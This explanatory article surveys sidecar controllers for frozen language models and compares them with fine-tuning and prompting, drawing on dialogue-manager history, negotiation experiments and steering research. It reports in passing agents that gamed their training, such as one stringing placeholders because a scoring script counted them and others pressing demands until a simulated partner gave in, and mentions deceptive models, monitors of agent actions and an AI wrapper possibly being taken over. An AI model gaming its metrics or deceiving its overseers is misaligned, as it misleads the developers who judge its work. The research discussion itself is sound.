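# Sidecar controllers for frozen language models, compared with fine-tuning and prompting

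## What a sidecar is and what it is compared with

In work on language-model agents, a sidecar is a separate module that keeps a running model of an agent's internal state (its mood, goal, next move or plan) and sends control signals to a language model whose weights stay fixed. Developers use one to make an agent behave in a chosen way. Two more familiar ways to do this are to ask for the behaviour in a prompt or to train it into the language model.

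A developer who wants a support assistant to stay calm with angry customers can prompt the language model, fine-tune it, or add a sidecar. Prompting is the quickest. The developer puts a paragraph of instructions before every conversation, telling the assistant to acknowledge the complaint and never to answer sarcasm with sarcasm. To fine-tune the model, the developer trains it further on a few thousand conversations in which skilled staff calmed people down, so that it stays calm without instructions. A sidecar is a small program that runs beside the language model without changing the model itself. It reads each message, updates a number for how tense the conversation has become, and signals the model to slow down or apologise when that number is high.

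### The parts

The language model in each version is the *generator*. It writes the agent's words or, where the agent can act, its commands to other software. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and picks each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights and activations. The *weights* are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The *activations* are numbers the network computes internally while it processes a particular text. A generator is *frozen* if nobody changes its weights.

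*Prompting* changes only the text the generator reads. *Fine-tuning* trains the generator further, which changes its weights. In fine-tuning by imitation, the developer supplies example replies and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces its own replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

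Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers use LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. *Parametric Session States Recover Retrieval Intent without Replaying History* (2026), which uses LoRA to store what happened in a search session, writes the update as

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A,$$

where $r$, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices (32 in that work) and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-32 update has 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. People who use LoRA often say that the base model stays frozen. That is true of $W$, but the generator computes with $W'$, so LoRA counts as fine-tuning.

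### The general form

Three lines describe most sidecars. At turn $t$ the agent has an input $x_t$, which is the conversation so far with the latest message at its end, and

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad c_t = g(z_t), \qquad y_t \sim p(y \mid x_t, c_t).$$

The function $f$, the *state model*, takes the old state and the new input and returns the new state $z_t$. The function $g$ turns the state into a *control signal* $c_t$. The generator $p$ produces the reply $y_t$ from the input and the signal, and $p$ stays the same throughout.

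For the support assistant, suppose a classifier rates the anger in each message from 0 to 1, and $f$ averages that rating with the previous tension. Tension starts at 0. Two furious messages (0.9 each) and then a polite one (0.2) give tensions of 0.45, 0.68 and 0.44. If $g$ signals for a careful tone whenever tension exceeds 0.4, the signal stays on for the third turn, whereas a rule based only on the polite message would have turned it off.

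The generator has a kind of memory even without the sidecar. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) formally describes a language model as a stateless map from context to output, which becomes a system with a state only because its output goes back into the window of text it reads. The two furious messages are still in that window on the third turn. The sidecar adds a short summary of them that a developer can read, log and overwrite.

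Developers may write $f$ and $g$ by hand, as in the tension example, or train them, but they do not train $p$. In *Multi-Head Latent Control* (2026), for example, small trained "heads" read the activations of a frozen model and decide whether it should answer, ask for information, call a tool, decline, or hand the problem to a stronger model. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, divides prompting the same way, with a frozen inner policy (the language model) and a learned outer policy that picks the prompt template, the worked examples, the amount of retrieved text and the number of planning passes.

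The signal can enter the generator in three places. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from IBM, provides a notation that covers both these and fine-tuning. In this notation, $p_\theta$ is the unmodified model with weights $\theta$.

| Where the change enters | Notation | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$ | The sidecar adds a line such as "acknowledge the complaint first" |
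| Activations | $p_\theta^h(x)$ | The sidecar adds a "calm" vector inside the network as the generator writes |
| Output probabilities | $d(p_\theta)(x)$ | The sidecar lowers the probability of curt or sarcastic words |
| Weights (fine-tuning) | $p_{\theta'}(x)$ | The developer trains on calm conversations; no signal at run time |

A text signal may come from an *advisor*, a small language model trained to write guidance into the prompt of a frozen generator. *Activation steering* adds a vector to the generator's activations, and the *steering strength* is the factor that multiplies the vector. Only the prompt route works when the generator is available purely as a text service. The activation route needs access to the network's internals, and the output route needs at least the token probabilities or some way to bias them.

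### From dialogue managers to language models and back

Before today's language models existed, dialogue systems already used separate modules to choose an action and to put it into words. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard design of the automated telephone systems used in call centres. One component turned the caller's speech into an abstract representation of what the caller meant. The system then updated its state $s_t$, which held the progress of the call and details such as a destination or a date. A policy chose the next action, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, and a text generator put that action into words.

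In the conventional version an engineer drew the policy by hand as a flow chart. Such systems were expensive to build and broke easily, partly because speech recognisers in public places and cars still got 15% to 30% of words wrong. The statistical version that Young and colleagues review therefore kept a probability for every possible state, the *belief state* $b_t$, and revised it after each turn:

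$$b_{t+1}(s') = \eta \, P(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum gives the probability that the conversation has moved into state $s'$, given where it probably was and what the system last did. The factor before it measures how well $s'$ fits the recogniser's output, $o_{t+1}$, and $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When a caller repeats a request, the probability of that request therefore gradually rises, even on a bad line, as long as the right words keep appearing among the recogniser's guesses. This is a state update of the form $f(z_{t-1}, x_t)$, with the system's last action as a further input. Young and colleagues mention the user's emotional state as a variable that a designer might track separately. A moderately large system could have more than $10^{10}$ states, so all practical systems relied on approximations.

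Inferring the state from the conversation became its own research problem, called *dialogue state tracking*. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Raux and Henderson, 2016) reviews the three competitions that first gave the problem shared data and measures. During the competitions, the field moved from generative trackers, which model how a hidden state produces the input the system receives, to discriminative trackers, which predict the state directly from the evidence.

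Researchers then began to build the pipeline's components from neural networks. *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016) describes a restaurant finder for Cambridge in which every part except the database lookup learned from data, about 680 typed conversations in all. The system still had belief trackers, a policy network and a generator. The policy network output a single vector that conditioned the generator's words, which resembles a modern control signal. Unlike a frozen generator, however, this one learned to use the vector during training.

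Four years later Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, dropped the separate modules. They objected that errors propagate through a pipeline, because a later module sees only what an earlier one passed on and cannot recover what was lost. They fine-tuned one language model, GPT-2, to write the belief state, then the chosen actions, then the reply, as one text. On MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about topics such as hotels, trains and restaurants, the share of conversations in which the system answered all the user's requests was 9.7 percentage points higher than for the best earlier system. The belief state could still be read, because the model wrote it out before replying. General-purpose chat models dropped that step too and went straight from the conversation to the answer.

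Separate controllers came back once generators became too large or too closed for most people to retrain. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023), RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than ChatGPT, picks the next dialogue action. A lookup table turns that action into an instruction in plain English, and a frozen ChatGPT follows it.

*Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a sidecar for a different reason. Researchers had long found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a dialogue model's words made the language drift until people could no longer understand it. To avoid this, Li and colleagues froze Llama-2-7B-chat and trained a small planner instead. At each turn, the planner reads the frozen model's numerical summary of the conversation and outputs 64 numbers, which a matrix expands into two artificial tokens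 at the front of the input. These tokens enter where a prompt does, but they are vectors that nobody could type. Li and colleagues first trained the planner and matrix to reproduce the model's ordinary behaviour, then fixed the matrix and used reinforcement learning to adjust the planner alone.

On Sotopia, a set of simulated negotiations and other social scenes judged by GPT-4, the steered model scored 3.59, against 3.24 without the planner and 3.53 for GPT-4 playing the same part. The lead over GPT-4 is well within the error margins, but the gain over the unsteered model is better supported. The planner has no memory between turns because it rereads the whole conversation each time, so in the general form its $f$ ignores $z_{t-1}$. In *LATENT-IM*, Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026) restore that memory, with explicit reference to the classical dialogue manager, and call their controller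 "a lightweight stateful sidecar".

### Where the word comes from, and what else it names

The term comes from software engineering, which borrowed it from the motorcycle sidecar. Netflix (2014) described its program Prana as a sidecar "attached" to a main application, giving programs not written in Java the features of Netflix's Java libraries. Burns and Oppenheimer, in *Design patterns for container-based distributed systems*, made the sidecar a standard pattern for containers, the sealed packages in which companies run server software. Their example is a log saver that runs beside a web server, collects its logs and sends them to storage. The same log saver works with any server that writes logs, engineers can upgrade it or roll it back on its own, and the server keeps running if the log saver crashes. Microsoft adds that operators create and retire a sidecar together with its parent application.

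Much of this carries over to language models. The frozen generator corresponds to the application that nobody wants to modify, and one controller might in principle serve several generators. The drawback that Burns and Oppenheimer point out also applies, since engineers have to test every combination of versions that might run together. The comparison doesn't hold for crashes, because a log saver has no influence on the pages the server sends out, whereas a controller changes the reply, and a faulty one can spoil every reply it changes.

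AI developers now use the word "sidecar" for almost anything that sits next to a model. CodeStory gave the name to the AI component of its code editor, and a terminal program for running coding agents is also called *Sidecar*. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) uses the word for a browser extension that keeps people occupied while they wait for an agent to finish. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) uses it for learned weight changes that an operator can revoke. None of these is a sidecar as the three equations define it.

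Monitors that only watch are not sidecars in that sense either. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), a second model computes how probable an agent's next tool call looks, as a sign of whether the call is a mistake. This takes about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds. The score goes to a guardrail and does not affect how the agent composes the call. The monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) becomes a controller when it intervenes. It checks a coding agent's planned step for signs of drift before the agent carries it out, and if it finds any, it obtains corrective advice for the agent. *Safety Sidecar* (Wang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. Its module revises an agent's risky actions before execution, but its memory holds only past repairs and no model of the agent's own condition.

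### Four measures

*Controllability* is how reliably the output shows the behaviour the signal is meant to produce. A single success rate can hide different kinds of failure. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) tests separately whether a signal reaches its target, whether reversing the signal reverses the behaviour, and whether more signal gives more of the behaviour. In its tests on frozen models, a stronger signal changed how much a model refused requests, in the right order, but never brought refusal to the target level or reversed it. For sentiment, the average over a batch of prompts came close to the target, while individual prompts missed it by a wide margin.

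*Auditability* is how well a person can tell from the system's records what made it act as it did. The support assistant's log might contain a tension of 0.68 and an instruction to apologise. These entries show what the sidecar sent, but not whether the instruction caused the apology, because the generator might have apologised anyway.

*Coherence* is whether the output stays fluent, on topic and consistent with what came before. It needs its own measure because control can reduce it. When Miehling and colleagues increased the strength of a method that directs a small model's attention towards its instructions, instruction-following improved up to a point, then both it and the quality of the answers declined.

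*Generality* is whether control still works, and the model keeps its other abilities, on tasks and models outside the training set. A controller that passes one such test may not have been tried on the others. Li and colleagues trained their planner in conversations with Llama-2 and then tested it, unchanged, with Llama-3 as the conversation partner, where it raised the score from 3.25 to 3.73. The planner was still steering Llama-2, so the result shows that it transfers to a new partner, but not whether it could steer a different model.

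## The cases for a separate controller, for fine-tuning and for prompting

Li and colleagues froze their generator because reinforcement learning had ruined the language of earlier dialogue systems. Those failures, many of them in negotiation games, are the oldest experimental evidence for a separate controller. Its supporters also want to be able to see and change an agent's state.

### The case for a separate controller

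Suppose the developer fine-tunes the support assistant until it stays calm. Training slightly adjusts a very large number of weights, and no single weight controls calmness. If the assistant then apologises too much, the developer has to write new examples, train again and check whether anything else has changed. In the sidecar version, tension is a single number that the developer can read in the log or set to zero to see how the assistant would have replied without it. The developer can also raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 and restore the old value the next day if customers complain.

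The same idea can apply to the agent's own choices. The generator could propose several next steps, small networks could score each one for honesty, helpfulness and harm, and a few lines of code could combine the scores and pick a step. Training would still shape the scoring networks, but a person could read and edit the code that sets the trade-off between honesty and helpfulness. One argument for this design is that fine-tuning may never tie a model to a single character. A language model learns from web text how to play many characters and how to tell which one a text calls for, and users keep finding prompts that draw fine-tuned models out of the character their developers chose.

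Many developers also have no way to retrain their generator. A company that rents a language model as a text service may have no access to its weights, and one that has the weights may lack the means to retrain it. *Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training*, an online post in favour of activation steering, says the usual training after pretraining requires large data sets labelled by skilled people, weeks to months of training and evaluation, specialist knowledge and substantial computing infrastructure. That is true of full-scale reinforcement learning from human ratings, but a LoRA run on a few thousand support conversations costs far less, so the argument from cost is weaker than the argument from access. Activation steering doesn't help the company that rents its model either.

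*Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, an essay on an online forum, makes a more ambitious argument about the safety of powerful systems. It argues that training a model only to continue text can't teach it what information to share, when and with whom. The model therefore needs a good operator, and the essay proposes a smaller AI for that job. The small AI would handle all contact with the outside world and consult the language model when needed. Developers would train the large model only to predict text and the small one to be aligned, which means pursuing what people actually want. The hope is that a small system that exchanges text with the large one is easier to align than a single opaque system that has to be both clever and good.

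The essay's author admits not knowing how to train the wrapper and concedes that a goal-seeking process inside the language model might take it over. A commenter raised what looks like the harder problem, which is that a wrapper too simple to understand a plan's subtle effects can't steer away from the harmful ones, while one clever enough to understand them is itself a powerful AI that has to be aligned. The author replied that the wrapper only has to stay manageable for one step beyond the best human researchers, after which the system could help with the next step. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence either way. The problem hardly arises for a support assistant, since a small program can judge anger well enough to be useful.

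The premise that nobody can inspect trained-in behaviour has also become weaker. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference on the first few tokens of random text revealed information about the subject, and adding that difference to the model's activations produced text similar in format to the fine-tuning material. An auditor could use this method to find out what a model was trained on, but it would not give the support team the assistant's estimate of how tense a conversation was at the third turn, or anything to adjust.

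### What the negotiation experiments found

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to ten points, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between human players and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network read the messages and wrote the replies without a separate record of the state of the negotiation, and it was fluent but gave in too easily.

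They then used reinforcement learning to make it bargain harder. The network negotiated with a copy of itself, and the final score adjusted the probability of every word it had written:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{j} R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_{t,j} \mid w_{t,<j}, x_t)\Big].$$

Here $w_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th word of the agent's message at turn $t$, and $R_t$ measures how far the eventual score exceeded the average. The formula does not separate a good demand from the words that expressed it, so if the agent wins with a clumsy sentence, training makes the clumsy words more probable too.

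When Lewis and colleagues let both copies of the model learn, the copies' language drifted away from human usage. They therefore froze the partner copy and added one round of ordinary imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. *Perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts human text, then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. A perplexity of 5 is like guessing among five equally likely words at each step. Lewis and colleagues point out that even the small rise may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. Their final system is therefore poor evidence that training a whole model ruins its language.

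It is better evidence that an agent trained against a simulated partner can learn tactics that work less well on people. Against the frozen imitator, the trained agent won by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people it scored 4.3, less than the 4.7 the imitator scored without reinforcement learning, because people walked away from more of its negotiations. It tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked on the simulated partner but annoyed real ones. A version that left the imitator's weights unchanged and planned at run time had the best average score against people, 5.2. It drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

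He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, split the agent into three parts. A parser made of simple rules turned each message into a *dialogue act*, so that "I am willing to pay $15" became `propose(price=15)`. A manager, which was a small neural network, saw only the sequence of acts and the scenario, and chose the next act. A generator then searched a collection of sentences written by people, found one with the right act that had followed a similar message, and filled in the price. Reinforcement learning changed only the manager. In terms of the general form, it adjusted a policy $\pi_\phi$ over signals:

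$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R_t\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(c_t \mid x_t)\Big].$$

The inner sum over words is gone. In the game of books, hats and balls, an average conversation has 6.6 messages of 7.6 words, so one player chooses about 25 words but decides what to do only three or four times. Credit for the final score is therefore divided among far fewer decisions, none of which concerns grammar.

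He and colleagues tested this design on the same game and on a new one, for which they collected 6,682 conversations between people haggling over items from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. They compared the design with networks that worked word by word. They trained both kinds of system by imitation, then applied reinforcement learning with three rewards: the agent's own profit, an equal outcome for both sides, and a long conversation. Paid online workers then chatted with one of the systems or with another person, and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable human.

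| Training | Haggling, word by word | Haggling, with manager | Books and hats, word by word | Books and hats, with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Rewarded for own profit | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Rewarded for equal outcome | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Rewarded for long conversation | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Human partners received 4.3 for haggling and 4.6 in the other game. After training by imitation alone, He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two designs. After reinforcement learning, the word-by-word systems mostly collapsed. In the haggling game, each system's three most common sentences made up 81.6% of its messages when the reward was profit, and 100% with either of the other two rewards.

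The comparison favours the separate manager in two ways. First, the experiments by He and colleagues left out the rounds of imitation that had protected the system of Lewis and colleagues, so the word-by-word systems were tested without a known remedy. Second, the manager's generator copies human sentences, so it can't become ungrammatical whatever the manager does.

Separation also did not make the manager pursue its goals well. In both games, the manager rewarded for equal outcomes reached less equal deals with people than the one trained only by imitation. The manager rewarded for profit learned to insist on its price, and only 22% of its haggling conversations ended in a deal, against 84% for the imitator. He and colleagues attribute this to the simulated partner used in training, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence. The system with the highest ratings in both games, 3.6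 and 4.2, used no reinforcement learning. It predicted the kind of act from human conversations and used hand-written rules for the details, such as splitting the difference in counter-offers. This result supports the argument from readability, since a developer can write such a rule only if the acts have known meanings.

In a later experiment, *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) returned to the negotiation over books, hats and balls and restored the extra rounds of imitation as a remedy for the word-by-word design. Their word-by-word agent scored 7.61 points, slightly more than the 7.27 of an agent with a separate policy. But during reinforcement learning, the number of different replies it used across all the test scenarios fell from 109 to 5, because it had learned to keep demanding the hat and the ball until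 the simulated partner yielded. The agent with the separate policy went from 58 different replies to 202. Its signals were symbols that the system had learned on its own during imitation, and reinforcement learning changed only the part that chose them.

On MultiWOZ, a collection of travel and restaurant conversations, Zhao and colleagues compared the language of two agents that each supplied everything the user had asked for in about 79% of conversations. Perplexity rose from 4.05 to 5.22 for the agent with a separate policy and from 3.98 to 17.11 for the word-by-word agent, which had learned to string together placeholders for train numbers and places because the scoring script counted them. One round of imitation for every hundred rounds of reinforcement learning improved the word-by-word agent's language but limited its success rate.

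Human judges saw a smaller difference. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) separated what to say from how to say it and ran 1,415 conversations with people, who rated the language from 1 to 5. Reinforcement learning lowered the rating from 3.68 to 3.60 for this design and from 3.56 to 3.52 for a word-by-word network. Repetition differed more clearly. The same message appeared twice or more in 12% of conversations when reinforcement learning changed all the weights, and in 1% when it changed only the part that chose what to say.

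These experiments make a good case for not applying reinforcement learning to word generation, but they are less informative about today's sidecars. The networks were tiny by current standards. Zhao and colleagues, like Yarats and Lewis, had also trained their generators to turn the signal into words before freezing them, and Meta later did the same for Cicero, its system for playing the board game Diplomacy. When a developer adds a sidecar to an existing language model, the generator was never trained on the signal.

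### The case for fine-tuning

The negotiation systems with a separate manager were pipelines. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues objected that errors in a pipeline pass from one module to the next. Zhao and Eskenazi (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Learning for Dialog State Tracking and Management*, add two practical problems. When users report that a system performs badly, its developers have to search every module for the cause. And when they retrain one module, the later ones receive input unlike what they were trained on, so improving one module can make the whole system worse. The support assistant has the second problem. If the developer installs a better anger classifier that gives lower ratings, the threshold of 0.4 will be too high.

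A single system trained on the final outcome has no separate parts to fit together. Zhao and Eskenazi used reinforcement learning to train state tracking and the choice of action together on a guessing game about 100 famous people, and the joint system beat a modular one. The test was modest, because the player was a simulator that answered yes, no or don't know in varied wording.

Another argument for fine-tuning is that a controller's signal can carry little information. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. The manager in He and colleagues' system chose among fewer than ten kinds of act, so each choice carried at most 3.3 bits, plus a price. Yarats and Lewis used 50 symbols, so a choice of one carries up to 5.6 bits. Zhao and colleagues' agent used ten symbols with 20 possible values each, which together carry up to 43 bits. A fine-tuned model has no such bottleneck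 between deciding and writing, so no information is lost there.

The argument is stronger against the old pipelines than against sidecars, because in the general form, $y_t \sim p(y \mid x_t, c_t)$, the generator reads the whole conversation as well as the signal. If the sidecar misses a customer's sarcasm, the generator may still detect it. A narrow signal still can't convey a finely graded decision by the sidecar, such as to apologise for the delay but not for the price.

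Josh Tobin and Isa Fulford of OpenAI make the modern case for fine-tuning in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. They led the work on Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. OpenAI built it by fine-tuning its reasoning model o3 on difficult browsing tasks. Tobin had previously built agents at a startup in what was then the usual way, where a person laid out a sequence of steps and language models made decisions at some of them. Such agents were quick to prototype but failed in real use, because nobody could foresee every situation and the models had not been trained for the decisions they had to make. Tobin concludes that optimising directly for the desired outcome gives much better results than combining models trained for other purposes.

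In *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a research agent with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, in which the agent takes 23 reasoning steps on average. The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 8.6% before training to 26.9% after, almost entirely because of that training. This demonstrates that direct training can teach a model a good deal, but Moonshot did not test how much a controller could have improved the model without this training.

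This record leads to a blunt objection to activation steering. Developers use enormous amounts of computing power to train a model, so it seems naive to then adjust it by hand with a vector and a rule of thumb. If they want different behaviour, they could find better data or improve the reward. The computer scientist Rich Sutton makes a more general version of this argument in "The Bitter Lesson", where he writes that methods that rely on computation have beaten methods that build in human ideas over the history of AI.

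The best reply is that some aims are easiest to express in the model's own concepts. A model forms many concepts during training, and a developer may want to use one without knowing how to describe it in a prompt or illustrate it with examples. Fine-tuning the support assistant on a thousand conversations with patient staff might teach it patience, or just to write short sentences and say "of course" a lot. If the network already represents patience as a direction in its activations, adding that direction specifies the aim more exactly than the conversations do. This holds only if the direction represents patience and nothing else, which an experimenter has to check in each case.

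Another answer is that training doesn't always produce what the developer intended. Tobin means it as encouragement when he calls "you get what you optimize for" probably the first lesson of machine learning. But the agent that demanded the hat and the ball until its partner gave in had learned exactly the behavior it was rewarded for.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, takes a middle position with *intentional design*. It proposes to find out what a model is learning during training and guide the training accordingly. It says it does not want to write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. If the approach works, developers could specify aims in the model's own terms and still end up with one trained model and no sidecar.

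Developers of chat models already put much of an assistant's character into its weights. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes how Anthropic does this with a constitution, a plain-text list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own replies according to the principles, and training uses the results. The character is then present in every conversation without any extra module. But the lecture stresses that the constitution is an input to training, not a description of how the model will behave. Someone who has read the principles still has to test the model to find out which ones it learned.

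Neither Tobin nor Fulford wants to train everything. Tobin would put hard rules, such as keeping an agent out of a certain database, into hand-written logic. Fulford thinks a fixed sequence of steps makes sense for predictable work. Their case for training is strongest for tasks with many unforeseen situations, where success is easy to score and the developer has the weights and the money.

### The case for prompting

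A developer can get a good deal of what a sidecar offers from text alone. The prompt might tell the support assistant to write a private note before each reply, recording how tense the conversation is, what the company has promised and what to do next. The note goes back into the context at the following turn. If $s$ stands for the instructions, then

$$(z_t, y_t) \sim p(z, y \mid x_t, z_{t-1}, s),$$

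and the generator does the work of the state model itself. GPT-2 had to be fine-tuned to write out its belief state in the system of Hosseini-Asl and colleagues. A capable modern model will do it on request.

Prompting requires no training. The developer can rewrite the instructions in a minute and test them the same afternoon, as easily on a rented model as on their own. When a better model comes out, they can copy the text to it. The note can also include facts that nobody planned a variable for, such as that the customer has phoned twice and needs the parcel by Friday. A support manager can read and correct it without knowing what activations are.

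Prompting also works well, as even researchers who develop alternatives acknowledge. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), who propose an improved method of activation steering, start from the finding that changing a model's weights or internal representations is often less effective than prompting, for instance when a developer wants the model to mention or avoid a particular concept.

The main weakness of prompting is that instructions reach the model in the same form as everything else it reads. A customer can argue with them, and in a long conversation they are only a few of the thousands of words that influence the model. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* raises the more serious worry that a deceptive model may not become honest when prompted to, whereas steering could act on its activations directly. This argument supports only sidecars that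 steer activations, because a model that ignores a prompt can also ignore an advisor's written guidance.

A sidecar that sends text automates prompting, and the case for using one over plain prompting rests on the fairly narrow question of whether the separate module can track the state better than the generator would, or with less compute, or in a form that people can rely on more. Tracking the state better than the generator becomes harder as generators improve.

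### Four disputed points

The sides disagree about how much control a signal gives. A fair test would apply all three methods to the same generator and target behaviours, and ask for different amounts of each behaviour, including its opposite. A sidecar is worth adding if it can make the assistant slightly or much warmer on demand while a prompt can only switch warmth on and off, but not if a carefully written prompt works as well. Fine-tuning would be better for behaviour that depends more on skill than tone, such as knowing when to abandon a line of research, if neither signals nor prompts could produce it.

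Controllers were first separated from language models to keep the text coherent, and the negotiation experiments support this reason where the alternative is reinforcement learning on words. They don't show whether it also holds against imitation, or for sidecars that change a model's activations, which may damage the text in their own way. Any comparison has to hold the amount of control equal, as Zhao and colleagues could do with success rates. The coherence argument for sidecars would lose most of its force if a fine-tuned model wrote as well as a steered one at the same level of control, but it would stand if fine-tuning did more harm to the model's language or other abilities.

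Whether a sidecar's record explains the agent's behaviour is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. An experimenter can set the logged tension to zero, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the apology disappears. The log is part of the explanation only if it does. The same experiment works on a prompted model's private note, and if editing notes changed behaviour just as reliably, sidecars would have no advantage in auditability. To argue that fine-tuning is as auditable, its defenders would need methods that explain individual replies, beyond identifying what subject a model was trained on.

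The last dispute is over generality. Prompting starts with an advantage because text can be copied to any model, while a vector works only in the network it came from. A controller that worked on a new generator without retraining would remove much of that advantage. Evidence that fine-tuning for one behaviour erodes a model's other abilities would also strengthen the case for sidecars. Tobin's side would gain support if a fine-tuned agent coped with situations its developers never planned for, and an agent with the same base model and a controller failed in them.

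## Keeping an agent's state outside the language model

The support assistant's tension score summarises messages that the generator can also read. If the state model is a fixed rule that starts from the same value every time, the state $z_t$ depends only on the conversation, so it can't contain information that the conversation lacks. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for rereading the full history, which is sufficient by construction because nothing has been deliberately left out, but is also "maximally non-selective". A separate state is therefore useful if it holds something that never entered the conversation, or if it makes what is there easier for the generator to use.

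### What rereading misses

In the word-guessing game Hangman, the host picks a secret word and must answer every guess consistently with it. If the host is a language model that sees only the public conversation, and two words both fit the clues, its input is the same whichever word it "chose", so nothing ties its next answer to one word. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that such an agent cannot both leave more than one word possible and guarantee answers that fit one fixed word.

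They also tested this by copying each game after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to name its word, and in the others they asked about five candidates, one at a time. Without private memory, four models confirmed the word they had named, and no other, in 2% to 12% of games. With a private note that the model rewrote after every turn, the figure was 76% to 100%. Because the model wrote the note itself, the experiment is evidence for a private store but not for a separate controller. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, add that some newer systems keep a model's hidden reasoning between turns, which would also work if the model wrote its secret there.

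A mood or tension score doesn't need to be kept secret, so the usual argument for storing one outside the model is that it makes the conversation easier for the model to use. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three models on 100-turn conversations about topics such as warehouse deliveries, asking at every turn for a figure such as the current stock. When the models saw the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, even though the questions stayed equally hard. Accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher when the models saw only the current ledger and the new message.

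A solver program supplied that ledger, so the ledger was always right. A real state model makes mistakes, so this gain is an upper limit. The language models tested (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) were also small or old. There may be a simpler remedy. In a separate test on arithmetic problems revealed piece by piece, Şenol deleted the model's earlier replies and kept all the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 0.69 to 0.90 without any state model.

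Newer models have less trouble remembering, but they sometimes fail to act on what they remember. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing rule, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and continued the conversation for up to 12 turns. Six models followed the rule and completed the task in at least 90% of tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 62%. After each failure, they asked the model to restate the rule in a copy of the conversation, and it could do so in 88.6% of cases. Repeating the rule to the model recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. The reminder contained nothing new, so it probably helped by making the rule more prominent. A sidecar that repeats its state at every turn could help in the same way.

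### A mood with momentum

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) describes a sidecar that gives an agent a mood made up of three numbers: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the agent feels). After each turn, VADER, a program that scores text using a list of positive and negative words, rates what the user and the model just wrote. All three numbers come from that one sentiment score, and the analysis uses only valence.

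Let $a_t$ be the mood, $s_t$ the new reading and $u_t$ the speed at which the mood is changing. The update is

$$u_{t+1} = m\,u_t + (1-m)(s_t - a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + u_{t+1}.$$

The inertia $m$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old speed carries over. The rest of the new speed comes from the gap between the reading and the mood. The sidecar then writes the mood into the generator's prompt as an instruction about tone.

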